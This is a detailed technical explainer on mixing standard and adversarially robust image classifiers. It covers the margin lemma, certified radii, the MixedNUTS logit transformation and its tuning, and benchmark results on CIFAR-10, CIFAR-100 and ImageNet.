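The formula developed from randomized smoothing, a method that averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of an image. Anderson and Sojoudi (2022), in *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, proved that noise with a mean of zero cannot move a flat decision boundary, even where moving it would improve robustness. They therefore shifted the input towards its true class. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a score g(x) whose sign is the predicted label, their smoothed score is

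$$g(x)+\gamma\,y(x)\,\|\nabla g(x)\|_*$$

Here y(x) is the true class, γ is the size of the shift, and the last factor is the fastest rate at which a small perturbation can change the score. For an l-infinity budget, this rate is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The true class is unknown at test time, so Anderson and Sojoudi substituted the label of the nearest example in a reserved part of the training data.

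Nearest-neighbour labels are too inaccurate for photographs. On CIFAR-10 they are right for only about 35% of clean images, while an adversarially trained network can reach 50% under attack. Bai and colleagues replaced them with the outputs of a robust network and extended the formula to any number of classes:

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma R_i}\,g_i(x)\;+\;\frac{\gamma R_i}{1+\gamma R_i}\,h_i(x)$$

The factor R_i adjusts how much the robust network counts for a particular image and class. A constant value of 1 worked better than the three gradient-based versions tested. With R_i = 1, the robust network's weight is α = γ/(1 + γ) for every image and class, so a γ of 4 gives a weight of 0.8.

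*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper by an overlapping team, suggests why the gradients were a poor guide. A gradient describes the network at a single point. A standard network can be nearly flat at one image and very steep a short distance away, so a small gradient doesn't mean its answer is reliable. An attacker may also be able to find perturbations where the gradient is small, which would give the standard network too much weight.

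### Why probabilities work better than logits

Averaging the logits instead of the probabilities would be just as easy, but it would give a fooled standard network much more influence. Since a logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant, averaging logits amounts to multiplying powers of the probabilities:

$$\text{score}_i\;\propto\;g_i(x)^{\,1-\alpha}\;h_i(x)^{\,\alpha}$$

If the standard network gives the true class a probability close to zero, the product of the two networks' probabilities is also close to zero, however high the robust network's probability is. In an average of probabilities, the standard network at worst adds 1 − α to a wrong class and nothing to the true one.

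For example, suppose α is 0.8 and the robust network gives the true class a probability of 0.60 and a wrong class 0.30. With averaged logits, the wrong class wins if the standard network gives it more than 16 times the probability of the true class, a ratio that attacks on standard networks easily exceed. With averaged probabilities, the true class gets at least 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48 and the wrong class at most 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 = 0.44, so the wrong class cannot win.

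Bai and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, using a standard ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained one. For each formula, they varied the weight and plotted accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255 against clean accuracy. Averaging probabilities with a constant R_i gave the best trade-off curve. This also held for a newer standard network (ConvNeXt-T) paired with a WideResNet-34 trained with TRADES, and for two ResNet-18s under l2 attacks with a radius of 0.5.

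### The margin lemma

Because the standard network's influence is limited, a sufficiently confident robust network determines the mixture's answer. Bai and colleagues state this as a lemma. Let y be the class that the robust network predicts for the unmodified image x, and let α be between 1/2 and 1. Suppose that for every perturbation δ within the budget and every other class i,

$$h_y(x+\delta)-h_i(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

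Then the mixture also predicts y for every perturbation within the budget.

To prove this, take any perturbed image and any other class i, and subtract the mixture's probability for i from its probability for y:

$$(1-\alpha)(g_y-g_i)+\alpha(h_y-h_i)\;\ge\;-(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\;=\;0$$

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g_y − g_i can't be lower than −1. The lemma's condition sets a lower limit on h_y − h_i. These limits cancel exactly in the mixture, so no other class can score higher than y. A tie would require the standard network to give class i a probability of exactly 1, which softmax approaches but never reaches.

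The only property of the standard network that the proof uses is that its outputs are probabilities. The guarantee therefore holds for any standard network, even against an attacker who knows both networks and the mixing weight. It also doesn't depend on the norm that defines the budget. However, the lemma guarantees only that the mixture keeps the robust network's label, which may be wrong.

The margin threshold, (1 − α)/α, falls as the mixing weight rises:

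| Mixing weight α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin threshold | 1 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

At a weight of 1/2, the robust network would have to be completely certain. Below 1/2, the threshold is greater than 1, which no margin can reach, so a standard network that puts all its probability on a wrong class always determines the label. Attacks can push standard networks very close to that state on almost every image, so such a mixture would have almost no robustness.

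The lemma is tight, meaning no lower threshold would work for every standard network. If the robust network's margin falls below the threshold at some point within the budget, a standard network that puts all its probability on the runner-up class at that point changes the mixture's answer. A less extreme standard network might give the wrong class a probability only 0.3 higher than the correct class, in which case, with α = 0.8, a robust margin of 0.075 is enough to keep the mixture's answer correct. The attacker also has to find a single perturbation that both fools the standard network and lowers the robust network's margin on the same class. The mixture can therefore withstand attacks on some images that the lemma doesn't cover.

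### A worked example

Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, the true class is A, and α is 0.8, which gives a threshold of 0.25. The table shows each network's probabilities for A, B and C, in that order.

| Image | Standard network | Robust network | Mixture | Mixture's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | (0.38, 0.42, 0.20) | (0.498, 0.340, 0.162) | A, correct |
| Attacked, first case | (0, 1, 0) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.48, 0.44, 0.08) | A, correct |
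| Attacked, second case | (0, 1, 0) | (0.48, 0.40, 0.12) | (0.384, 0.520, 0.096) | B, wrong |

The robust network alone misclassifies the clean image as B, but B leads A by only 0.04. The standard network assigns A a probability close to 1, which easily reverses that lead in the mixture.

In both attacked cases, the standard network is completely wrong and the robust network alone would be right. The robust network's margin is 0.30 in the first case, which is above the threshold, and 0.08 in the second, which is below it. The second attack succeeds only because the standard network is part of the classifier, which is a drawback of mixing.

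A weight above about 0.926 would prevent this error by lowering the threshold below 0.08, where the second attack fails. The mixed classifier would still label the clean image correctly, because the robust network's lead for B is so small. However, if the robust network favoured the wrong class by 0.20 on another clean image, the standard network could correct the mistake at a weight of 0.8 but not at 0.926.

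In general, if the standard network is certain of the true class, the mixture corrects the robust network's mistake on a clean image when the robust network's lead over the true class is below the threshold. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the confidence margin in this condition, which is the gap between the robust network's top two classes. The margin equals the lead over the true class only when the true class is the robust network's second choice. If the robust probabilities were (0.05, 0.50, 0.45), the margin would be 0.05, but B would lead A, the true class, by 0.45 and the mixture would still answer B.

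### Certified radii

The lemma requires the robust network's margin to stay above the threshold for every perturbation within the budget. An attack can only estimate the lowest margin, so a certificate needs a mathematical limit on how fast the margin can fall. A Lipschitz constant provides one, since it is the most that a probability can change per unit of perturbation. Bai and colleagues proved that the mixture keeps the robust network's label for every perturbation no larger than

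$$r=\min_{i\ne y}\ \frac{h_y(x)-h_i(x)-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}{\mathrm{Lip}(h_y)+\mathrm{Lip}(h_i)}$$

The numerator is the amount by which the robust network's lead on the unmodified image exceeds the threshold, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which an attacker can reduce that lead. With α = 1, the formula gives the usual certified radius of the robust network alone. If the lead does not exceed the threshold, the formula gives no useful certificate.

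A Lipschitz constant that covers all possible images is usually far too large to be useful for ordinary robust networks, but the proof also works with a local constant that holds only within the budget around one image. Bai and colleagues used PGD to estimate the local constant for a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, and found that an attack at 8/255 changed a class's probability by at most 0.125 on average. This is weak support for the certificate because PGD may miss larger changes, and the average covers all ten CIFAR-10 classes, most of which usually have low probabilities throughout. The probabilities of the two classes that determine the label could change by much more.

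Randomized smoothing gives real certificates for the l2 norm. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee for the method. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the smoothed classifier's two highest probabilities are h_y and h_y′, its label cannot change within a radius of

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_y)-\Phi^{-1}(h_{y'})\right)$$

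The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. When a smoothed classifier serves as the robust half of a mixture, Bai and colleagues proved that the radius becomes

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha h_y)-\Phi^{-1}(\alpha h_{y'}+1-\alpha)\right)$$

This is the original formula applied to the worst possible mixture, in which the standard network gives all its probability to the runner-up.

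Take σ = 0.5 and smoothed probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05. The smoothed probabilities also have a known Lipschitz constant, about 0.8/σ, so both certificates apply:

| Certificate | Smoothed classifier alone | Mixture with α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| From the Lipschitz constant | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| From randomized smoothing | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Mixing reduces the better certificate by more than half and also limits how large the certified radius can be. The radius of a smoothed classifier alone grows without limit as its top probability approaches 1, but the mixture's radius with α = 0.8 never exceeds 0.84σ.

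A fair comparison also has to account for clean accuracy, since mixing improves it. Bai and colleagues paired a standard CIFAR-10 network (97.25% clean accuracy) with a heavily smoothed classifier. They chose the weight so that the mixture matched the clean accuracy of a less heavily smoothed classifier used alone. With Lipschitz certificates, the mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones, but with the tighter smoothing certificates, the classifier used alone certified more images. Their explanation is that smoothed classifiers are often right but not confident under large perturbations, while the mixture needs a margin above the threshold.

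The certificates also don't cover the clean images that the robust network misclassifies and the mixture corrects. The lemma applies only where the mixture gives the same label as the robust network, so it doesn't guarantee that these corrections hold under even a tiny perturbation.

### The confidence property

Mixing works well only if the robust network has large margins when it is right under attack and small margins when it is wrong on clean images. A threshold between the two then allows the standard network to correct many clean mistakes without causing many errors under attack. Bai and colleagues measured the average confidence margins of the two ResNet-18s described at the start, attacking each network separately at 8/255:

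| Test images | Standard, when right | Standard, when wrong | Robust, when right | Robust, when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.982 | 0.698 | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Under 20-step PGD | 0.602 | 0.998 | 0.768 | 0.635 |
| Under AutoAttack | none right | 0.986 | 0.774 | 0.553 |

The robust network's average margin is 0.768 on images it classifies correctly under PGD and 0.434 on clean images it misclassifies. The medians are further apart, at 0.933 and 0.378. To measure margins under AutoAttack, Bai and colleagues changed its two Auto-PGD attacks to return the perturbation with the smallest margin they found, even if the predicted label had not changed. They left out the other two attacks, which were slow and did not fool the network on any further images.

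The standard network, by contrast, has a higher average margin when PGD has fooled it (0.998) than when it is right on clean images (0.982). Its margin of 0.602 when right under PGD means little, because it was right on only 0.1% of the attacked images. The lemma already assumes that the standard network is wrong and completely certain, so this overconfidence doesn't weaken the guarantee. The standard network's near-certainty on clean images lets the mixture correct the robust network's mistakes.

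The medians roughly indicate which weights are useful. At α = 0.52, the threshold is 0.92, and the measured margins exceed it on more than half of the images that the robust network gets right under PGD. At α = 0.73, the threshold is 0.37, close to the median margin of the robust network's clean mistakes. Up to about that weight, the standard network can correct roughly half of those mistakes, if it is certain of the true class and the robust network ranks that class second.

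The mixture's measured accuracy follows the same pattern. When Bai and colleagues attacked the whole mixture with PGD, its accuracy rose from near zero to more than 30% as the weight passed 0.5, which is over two thirds of the robust network's 44.17%. Above 0.5, clean accuracy fell much more slowly than accuracy under attack had risen.

In their comparisons of logits and probabilities, Bai and colleagues found that mixing could halve the robust network's clean error rate while keeping 80% of its accuracy under attack for all three pairs of networks. This is a better trade-off than either network offers alone, but the loss of robustness is still considerable. A robust network with 44% accuracy under attack would lose about 9 points. The tests used PGD with 10 or 20 steps, not AutoAttack.

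This confidence pattern appears to be common among robust networks, though no theorem guarantees that robust training produces it. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai and colleagues examined published robust networks with different designs and training losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. To make the networks comparable, they rescaled each image's logits to mean 0 and variance 1. Every network had a higher median margin when it was right than when it was wrong, on both clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the margins of wrong predictions were very small, so another class was usually a close second. The ImageNet networks had larger margins overall.

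The best mixing weight differs between pairs of networks because margins depend on the scale of the logits. In the second attacked case of the worked example, tripling the robust logits changes the robust probabilities from (0.48, 0.40, 0.12) to about (0.63, 0.36, 0.01). The margin rises to 0.26, just above the threshold, so the mixture now predicts A. It still classifies the clean image correctly with the same scaling. *MixedNUTS* applies nonlinear changes to the logits that are designed to widen this difference in confidence further.

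## MixedNUTS: reshaping the robust model's confidence without training

*MixedNUTS* (Bai et al., 2024) passes the robust network's logits through a formula with three adjustable parameters before mixing the two networks' outputs. This widens the gap between the robust network's margins when it is right under attack and its margins when it is wrong on clean images. Both networks keep their weights, and the formula almost never changes which class the robust network ranks highest. It therefore has almost no effect on the robust network's accuracy alone, but it changes which network determines the mixture's answer.

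### A one-hot output for the standard network

The standard network has the opposite pattern and is often most confident when an attack has fooled it. Dividing its logits by a temperature T below 1 raises its confidence on every input, but only slightly where it is already nearly certain. For example, T = 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 on a clean image to 0.992, 0.008 and 0.0005, which raises the margin from 0.82 to 0.98. If the network has a margin of 0.998 on an attacked image that fools it, that margin can rise by at most 0.002.

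Bai and colleagues use the limit T = 0, where the output is one-hot, with a probability of 1 for the top class and 0 for every other class. The margin is then 1 on every image, whether the prediction is right or wrong. This discards the standard network's confidence, so a prediction with a narrow original margin counts as much as a nearly certain one. But the mixture needs only a label from the standard network, so any classifier can fill that role, including a large vision-language model.

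### Operations on the robust network's logits

The robust network's confidence pattern is already useful, and the aim is to exaggerate it. For robust logits z₁ to z_K with mean z̄ and standard deviation sd(z), the transformed logits are

$$v_i=\mathrm{GELU}\!\left(\frac{z_i-\bar z}{\mathrm{sd}(z)}+c\right)\qquad\qquad \tilde z_i=s\,|v_i|^{\,p}\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i)$$

Softmax then turns the transformed logits into probabilities for the mixture.

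The fraction is layer normalisation, which gives each image's logits a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, but the later steps do not, so their inputs must be in a predictable range. Normalisation can also separate two kinds of uncertainty. The largest logit leads by 0.1 both in the set 0.9, 1 and 1.1 and in the set −2, 1 and 1.1. Softmax gives the two sets similar margins, 0.035 and 0.049. After normalisation, the margins are 0.51 and 0.03, because two classes compete closely in the second set but not in the first. Bai and colleagues suggest that such competition is more common when the network is wrong.

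For ImageNet, MixedNUTS computes the mean and standard deviation from only the 250 highest logits. The remaining classes have tiny probabilities and hardly affect the answer, but their logits would strongly affect both statistics.

The constant c shifts the normalised logits, and GELU pulls the low ones towards zero. GELU, a smooth function common in neural networks, equals u × Φ(u), where Φ(u) is the share of a standard normal distribution below u. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged (3 becomes 2.996) and brings large negative ones close to zero (−3 becomes −0.004). With a negative c, only classes whose logits are well above average keep a substantial value.

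The power p then enlarges numbers above 1 and shrinks those below it. At p = 3.57, a value of 2 becomes 11.9 and a value of 0.5 becomes 0.08. The formula takes the absolute value first and restores the sign afterwards, because a fractional power of a negative number is not a real number. Finally, s scales the result to set the overall level of confidence.

Without GELU and with p = 1, the formula would only normalise the logits and change their temperature. That would raise or lower confidence on all images together, whereas the nonlinear steps can raise it on some and lower it on others.

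### When each network determines the answer

The one-hot output reduces the mixture to a simple rule. Suppose the standard network's answer is class j and the robust network's highest class is k. If they are the same, the mixture gives that answer. If they differ, class k scores αh̃_k and class j scores αh̃_j + 1 − α, where h̃ stands for the transformed robust probabilities. No other class can win, since it gets no help from the standard network and scores no higher than k. The mixture therefore follows the robust network only if

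$$\tilde h_k-\tilde h_j\;>\;\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

and otherwise follows the standard network. The margin lemma still applies to the transformed probabilities.

Bai and colleagues chose these settings for their main experiments:

| Dataset | s | c | p | α | Margin threshold | Top normalised logit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.00 | −1.10 | 4.00 | 0.999 | 0.001 | about 1.4 |
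| CIFAR-100 | 0.612 | −2.14 | 3.57 | 0.986 | 0.014 | about 3.4 |
| ImageNet | 0.0235 | −0.286 | 2.71 | 0.997 | 0.003 | about 4.8 |

The standard network can still influence the prediction at a mixing weight of 0.999, because the transformation makes the robust network's probabilities almost equal when no class stands out. On CIFAR-10, they are then all close to 0.1, and the differences between them can be smaller than 0.001.

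The last column restates the threshold in terms of the logits. It follows from the formula if GELU and the power have reduced every other logit to nearly zero. On CIFAR-100, the robust network overrides the standard one only if its top logit is about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. The highest possible value with K classes is √(K − 1), which is 3 for 10 classes and 9.95 for 100, so the thresholds on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

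### Three cases with the CIFAR-100 settings

The cases below apply the CIFAR-100 settings to different pairs of top logits. The margins before transformation are approximate because they assume that the other 98 logits follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

| Two highest normalised logits | The same two after transformation | Margin before | Margin after | Network that determines the answer |
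|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 and 3.0 | 337 and 0.16 | 0.95 | 1.000 | Robust |
| 3.2 and 3.0 | 0.43 and 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.004 | Standard |
| 6.1 and 6.0 | 83 and 76 | 0.04 | 0.999 | Robust |

For the top logit in the second case, the shift gives 3.2 − 2.14 = 1.06. GELU reduces this to 0.907, the power to 0.705 and the scale to 0.43. The logits of the other 98 classes are very close to 0. Softmax then gives the top class a probability of 1.53% and the runner-up 1.17%, so the margin is 0.0036, far below the threshold of 0.014. The top class leads each of the remaining classes by only 0.005, so the standard network determines the answer whichever class it predicts.

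In a three-class illustration by Bai and colleagues, the transformation raises the margin from 0.70 to 0.93 when one class is clearly ahead and lowers it from 0.047 to 0.0013 when two classes compete. They describe this as reducing the robust network's influence when classes compete. The third case in the table is an exception because both logits are far above the cutoff, so the power magnifies the small gap between them and the robust network's prediction prevails with almost full confidence. The transformation therefore depends on the size of the top logit as well as its lead.

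### The optimisation problem

The settings should give the mixture the highest possible clean accuracy while keeping its robust accuracy above a chosen level. Solving this directly would require an attack on the whole mixture for every candidate setting. Bai and colleagues replace it with a problem about the robust network alone:

$$\min_{s,\,p,\,c,\,\alpha}\ \Pr_{\text{clean, wrong}}\left[m\ge\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr_{\text{attacked, right}}\left[m_{\min}\ge\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right]\ge\beta$$

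Here m is the transformed network's margin on a clean image that it mislabels. The objective is to minimise the share of these mistakes whose margins are too large for the standard network to correct. The constraint applies to images that the robust network still labels correctly under attack. For each one, m_min is the smallest margin an attacker can produce, and at least a share β of these margins must reach the threshold. If the robust network has 60% robust accuracy and β is 0.985, the lemma guarantees the mixture a robust accuracy of at least 59.1%.

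One of the two assumptions that connect this problem to the original one is that the transformation never changes the robust network's predicted class. The guarantee of robust accuracy depends on this assumption. GELU violates it slightly, because its output dips just below zero for moderately negative inputs and returns towards zero for more negative ones. The effect is negligible. The CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy changed from 93.27% to 93.25%, and the accuracies on the other two datasets were unchanged to two decimal places.

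The claim about clean accuracy assumes that the standard network is right on every clean image that the robust network gets right. The mixture is then right on these images too, so only the robust network's mistakes matter. The proof also requires the robust network's margin to be unrelated to whether the standard network is right. This is doubtful, since an ambiguous picture is probably hard for both networks. Bai and colleagues offer a correction that counts only the robust network's mistakes on images that the standard network labels correctly. The settings would then depend on the standard network, whereas with the simpler version, a user can replace that network without retuning.

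The CIFAR-100 results suggest that the simplifying assumptions introduce little error on that dataset. The standard network's clean accuracy is 16.2 points higher than the robust network's, and the optimisation left 50.0% of the robust network's clean mistakes above the threshold. The assumptions therefore predict a clean-accuracy gain over the robust network of half the difference, or 8.1 points, and the measured gain was 7.9 points.

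### The attack and the grid search

Bai and colleagues find the smallest margins with minimum-margin AutoAttack, the version described in the previous section, which returns the smallest margin it finds even if the label does not change. They run it once on 1,000 images, against the robust network with normalised logits but without the other steps of the transformation. They save the logits of the attacked images that the network still labels correctly and of the clean images it mislabels.

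The search then tries eight values each of s, p and c, which makes 512 combinations. For each combination, it does the following:

1. Apply the transformation to the saved logits and compute the margins.
2. Set the threshold at the level that a share β of the attacked margins reach.
3. Count the share of clean mistakes whose margins reach the same threshold.

The best combination has the lowest share in step 3, and its mixing weight α is 1/(1 + threshold). A lower α raises the threshold and lets the standard network correct more mistakes, so the best α is the lowest one that satisfies the constraint. The search therefore needs no separate grid for α.

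The attack on 1,000 images took about 63 minutes for CIFAR-100 and 170 minutes for ImageNet on one Nvidia RTX-8000 graphics processor. The grid search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. A user who wants a different balance can change β and repeat only the search, because the saved logits do not depend on β. A lower β allows more of the images that the robust network classifies correctly under attack to fall below the threshold, which gives the standard network more influence. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.985 for both CIFAR datasets and 0.99 for ImageNet.

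When β is this close to 1, very few images determine the threshold. The CIFAR-100 network labelled about 430 of the 1,000 attacked images correctly, so with a β of 0.985, only six margins can fall below the threshold. The number is about the same on ImageNet. A different sample of 1,000 images could therefore give a noticeably different mixing weight, even though the method fits only four numbers.

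The settings selected on CIFAR-10 were also at the edge of the search grid, with the largest s and p tried and the smallest c. Better settings may lie outside the grid, although Bai and colleagues warn that very large powers can cause numerical problems. They found that many combinations gave similar results on CIFAR-100, so any improvement may be small.

Bai and colleagues suggest that one network's settings can serve another whose gradients are unavailable, and the edge of the grid matters more here. Three robust CIFAR-10 networks had the same best values of s and c, 5.0 and −1.1, with powers of 4.0, 4.0 and 2.71. But 5.0 and −1.1 are limits of the main CIFAR-10 grid, so if the same limits applied to all three networks, the agreement may partly reflect the grid. For networks without accessible gradients, Bai and colleagues also suggest adapting a black-box attack to record the smallest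 margin, or choosing the settings by hand, as they did in their early prototypes.

### Contributions of the individual steps

Bai and colleagues measured the effect of changing or removing parts of the method on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, T = 0, tuned on 1,000 images | 82.8% | 41.6% |
| T = 0.5 for the standard network | 82.8% | 41.4% |
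| T = 1 (ordinary probabilities) | 82.8% | 41.3% |
| Tuned on 300 images | 83.0% | 41.5% |
| Tuned on 100 images | 85.1% | 39.5% |
| GELU as the only transformation | 77.9% | 40.4% |
| Mixture without nonlinear transformation | 77.6% | 39.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the tuned transformation of the robust logits, and little comes from GELU alone. The one-hot output also adds little, since T = 0 and T = 1 differ by three images in 1,000. Its main advantage is a simple decision rule, which makes the search possible without the standard network. It also makes testing harder because it has no useful gradient, so an attacker needs a substitute.

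Tuning on 300 images, or three per class, worked about as well as tuning on 1,000, but tuning on 100 moved the balance towards clean accuracy. A robust network with 43% robust accuracy classifies only about 43 of those 100 images correctly under attack, so the 1.5% of them allowed to fall below the threshold is less than one image. The smallest margin in the sample then practically sets the threshold, and a small sample is likely to miss the lowest margins found in a larger one.

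Replacing GELU with ReLU, a simpler function that sets negative numbers to zero, or using neither, barely changed the search's results. On a small CIFAR-10 network, 67.1% of clean mistakes stayed above the threshold in all three cases. On CIFAR-100, the shares were 50.0% with GELU, 50.0% with ReLU and 50.4% with neither. Without either function, the best powers were 9.14 and 10.5, and the CIFAR-100 version needed a scale of 0.000005 to compensate. A high enough power seems to have the same effect as the cutoff, but Bai and colleagues chose GELU because it reached the same result with more moderate numbers.

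They also tracked the difference between two median margins, one for images the robust network gets right under AutoAttack and one for clean images it gets wrong:

| Dataset | Original logits | After normalisation | After the full transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.534 | 0.386 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.376 | 0.481 | 0.973 |
| ImageNet | 0.525 | 0.837 | 0.980 |

Bai and colleagues write that normalisation itself slightly widens this gap. It does on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it narrows the gap on CIFAR-10. The full transformation brings the gap close to its maximum of 1 on all three datasets.

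These medians make the separation look better than it is. The constraint depends on the lowest 1% or 1.5% of the margins under attack, and on CIFAR-100 half of the clean mistakes have margins above the resulting threshold, so the standard network cannot correct those mistakes.

### Margins after a new attack

The search uses perturbations that minimise the robust network's margin before the shift, GELU, power and scale are applied. An attacker targets the network after these steps, when a different perturbation may do the most damage. For example, one perturbation of a CIFAR-100 image might leave top logits of 6.1 and 6.0, and another might leave 3.3 and 2.5. Minimum-margin AutoAttack would return the first because its margin before transformation is smaller, about 0.04 compared with 0.08. After transformation, the first has a margin of 0.999, while the second has a margin of 0.009, which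 is below the threshold. The search would therefore wrongly count the image as safe.

Bai and colleagues measured this error on CIFAR-100 by attacking the transformed network and recomputing the threshold with the same s, p and c. The share of clean mistakes above the threshold rose from 50.0% to 66.7%. Keeping 98.5% of the true smallest margins above the threshold would therefore let the standard network correct at most a third of the robust network's mistakes, instead of half. By the same arithmetic as before, clean accuracy would rise by about 5.4 points instead of 8.1. Bai and colleagues conclude that the search still lowers the true objective effectively. It does move the objective in the right direction, but imprecisely.

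Because of the error, the published mixing weight doesn't satisfy the constraint at its stated level, so the lemma guarantees less robust accuracy than β suggests. The mixtures' measured robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were 98.1%, 98.0% and 98.2% of those of the robust networks, compared with targets of 98.5%, 98.5% and 99%. The shortfalls are small, at less than a point each, because the mixtures also withstand attacks on some images that the lemma doesn't cover.

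### Tuning on test images

Bai and colleagues tuned the settings on 1,000 of the images that they later used to measure accuracy. Results on those images could be too favourable, so they also reported the accuracies separately:

| Dataset | Clean, images used for tuning | Clean, other images | Robust, images used for tuning | Robust, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.20% | 95.18% | 69.20% | 69.77% |
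| CIFAR-100 | 82.80% | 83.11% | 41.60% | 41.82% |
| ImageNet | 82.60% | 81.20% | 60.80% | 57.93% |

The CIFAR figures show no sign of overfitting, since robust accuracy is slightly higher on the images the search did not use. On ImageNet, it is 2.9 points lower on the unused images. Bai and colleagues attribute this to chance, because their 5,000 ImageNet test images include only five per class. With 1,000 images in one group and 4,000 in the other, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Comparing the robust network's own accuracy on the two groups would be a better check, since it would show whether the images used for tuning were easier.

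A user could avoid the problem by tuning on labelled images that neither network was trained on and that are not used in the final test. Training images would be a poor substitute because robust networks resist attacks much better on them than on new images, so margins measured on them would overstate the network's reliability on new images.

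## Benchmark results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

For each dataset, Bai and colleagues took the network with the highest verified robust accuracy on RobustBench when they submitted their paper and paired it with a standard network pretrained on a large image collection. The table gives the accuracies of both networks and of their MixedNUTS mixture. The attack budgets are the usual ones for each dataset.

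| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust: RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard: ResNet-152 | 98.50% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust: WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard: ResNet-152 | 91.38% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | Robust: Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
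| ImageNet | Standard: ConvNeXt V2-L | 86.18% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |

RaWideResNet-70-16 is a redesigned WideResNet-70-16. Swin-L is a vision transformer, which applies the type of network used in most language models to pieces of an image. ConvNeXt V2-L is a convolutional network. In the paper's list of these networks, the "standard" and "robust" column headings are swapped. The mixtures' robust accuracies come from a version of AutoAttack adapted to MixedNUTS.

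On all three datasets, the mixture recovers between a third and a half of the difference in clean accuracy between its two networks, at a cost of about one point of robust accuracy:

| Dataset | Clean gap between the networks | Clean points gained | Share of gap closed | Robust points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.23 | 1.92 | 37% | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.16 | 7.86 | 49% | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | 7.26 | 2.56 | 35% | 1.06 |

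On CIFAR-10, a much cruder combination that uses the standard network for a random 37% of the images could reach the same clean accuracy, but robust accuracy would fall to about 45%.

Whether the exchange is worth making depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share q of the images come from an attacker who uses the full budget, and all errors are equally harmful. The expected accuracy is then (1 − q) times the clean accuracy plus q times the robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the mixture does better than either network alone when q is between about 5% and 59%. The range is 17% to 90% on CIFAR-100 and 7% to 71% on ImageNet. If attacks are rarer than that, the standard network alone makes fewer errors. If a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake, a user would switch to the mixture, and then to the robust network, at lower values of q.

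### Why CIFAR-100 gains most

The robust network misclassifies 2,478 of 10,000 clean images on CIFAR-100, compared with 673 on CIFAR-10. Mixing reduces these errors by only a slightly larger percentage on CIFAR-100 (32%) than on CIFAR-10 (29%), but the total reduction is much larger because there are more errors to correct. The standard network correctly classifies most of the CIFAR-100 images that the robust network gets wrong.

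On ImageNet, mixing removes only 12% of the robust network's clean errors. One reason is that the standard network misclassifies 13.8% of the images, so even a mixture that matched its accuracy would remove only about a third of the errors. The larger margins of robust ImageNet networks also make their mistakes harder to override, and Bai and colleagues set a slightly stricter robustness constraint on ImageNet than on CIFAR.

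The mixture loses about 2% of the robust network's accuracy under attack on every dataset. The loss in percentage points is small on CIFAR-100 mostly because the robust network's accuracy under attack is lower there, at 42.67% compared with 71.07% on CIFAR-10. Bai and colleagues report a relative loss of 0.98% on ImageNet, but their accuracies give 1.78%. They also write that the relative fall in clean errors is 6 to 21 times the relative rise in errors under attack. That is correct for the two CIFAR datasets, but the ratio on ImageNet is 4.6.

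### Comparison with plain mixing and TRADES

MixedNUTS had higher clean and robust accuracy on all three datasets than plain mixing, which omits the nonlinear transformation. In the 1,000-image CIFAR-100 test of the method's individual steps, plain mixing gained about as much clean accuracy over the robust network alone as it lost in robust accuracy. MixedNUTS was 5.2 percentage points more accurate than plain mixing on clean images and 1.7 points more accurate under attack.

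A method can look better or worse depending on the setting at which its clean and robust accuracies are measured, so Bai and colleagues also compared whole trade-off curves on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used four WideResNet-34-10 networks trained with TRADES at β values of 0 (ordinary training), 0.1, 0.3 and 6 (the default). The networks with β = 0 and β = 6 also served as the standard and robust classifiers in the mixtures. For MixedNUTS, they tested values of 1, 0.96, 0.93, 0.8 and 0 for the share of margins under attack that must reach the threshold.

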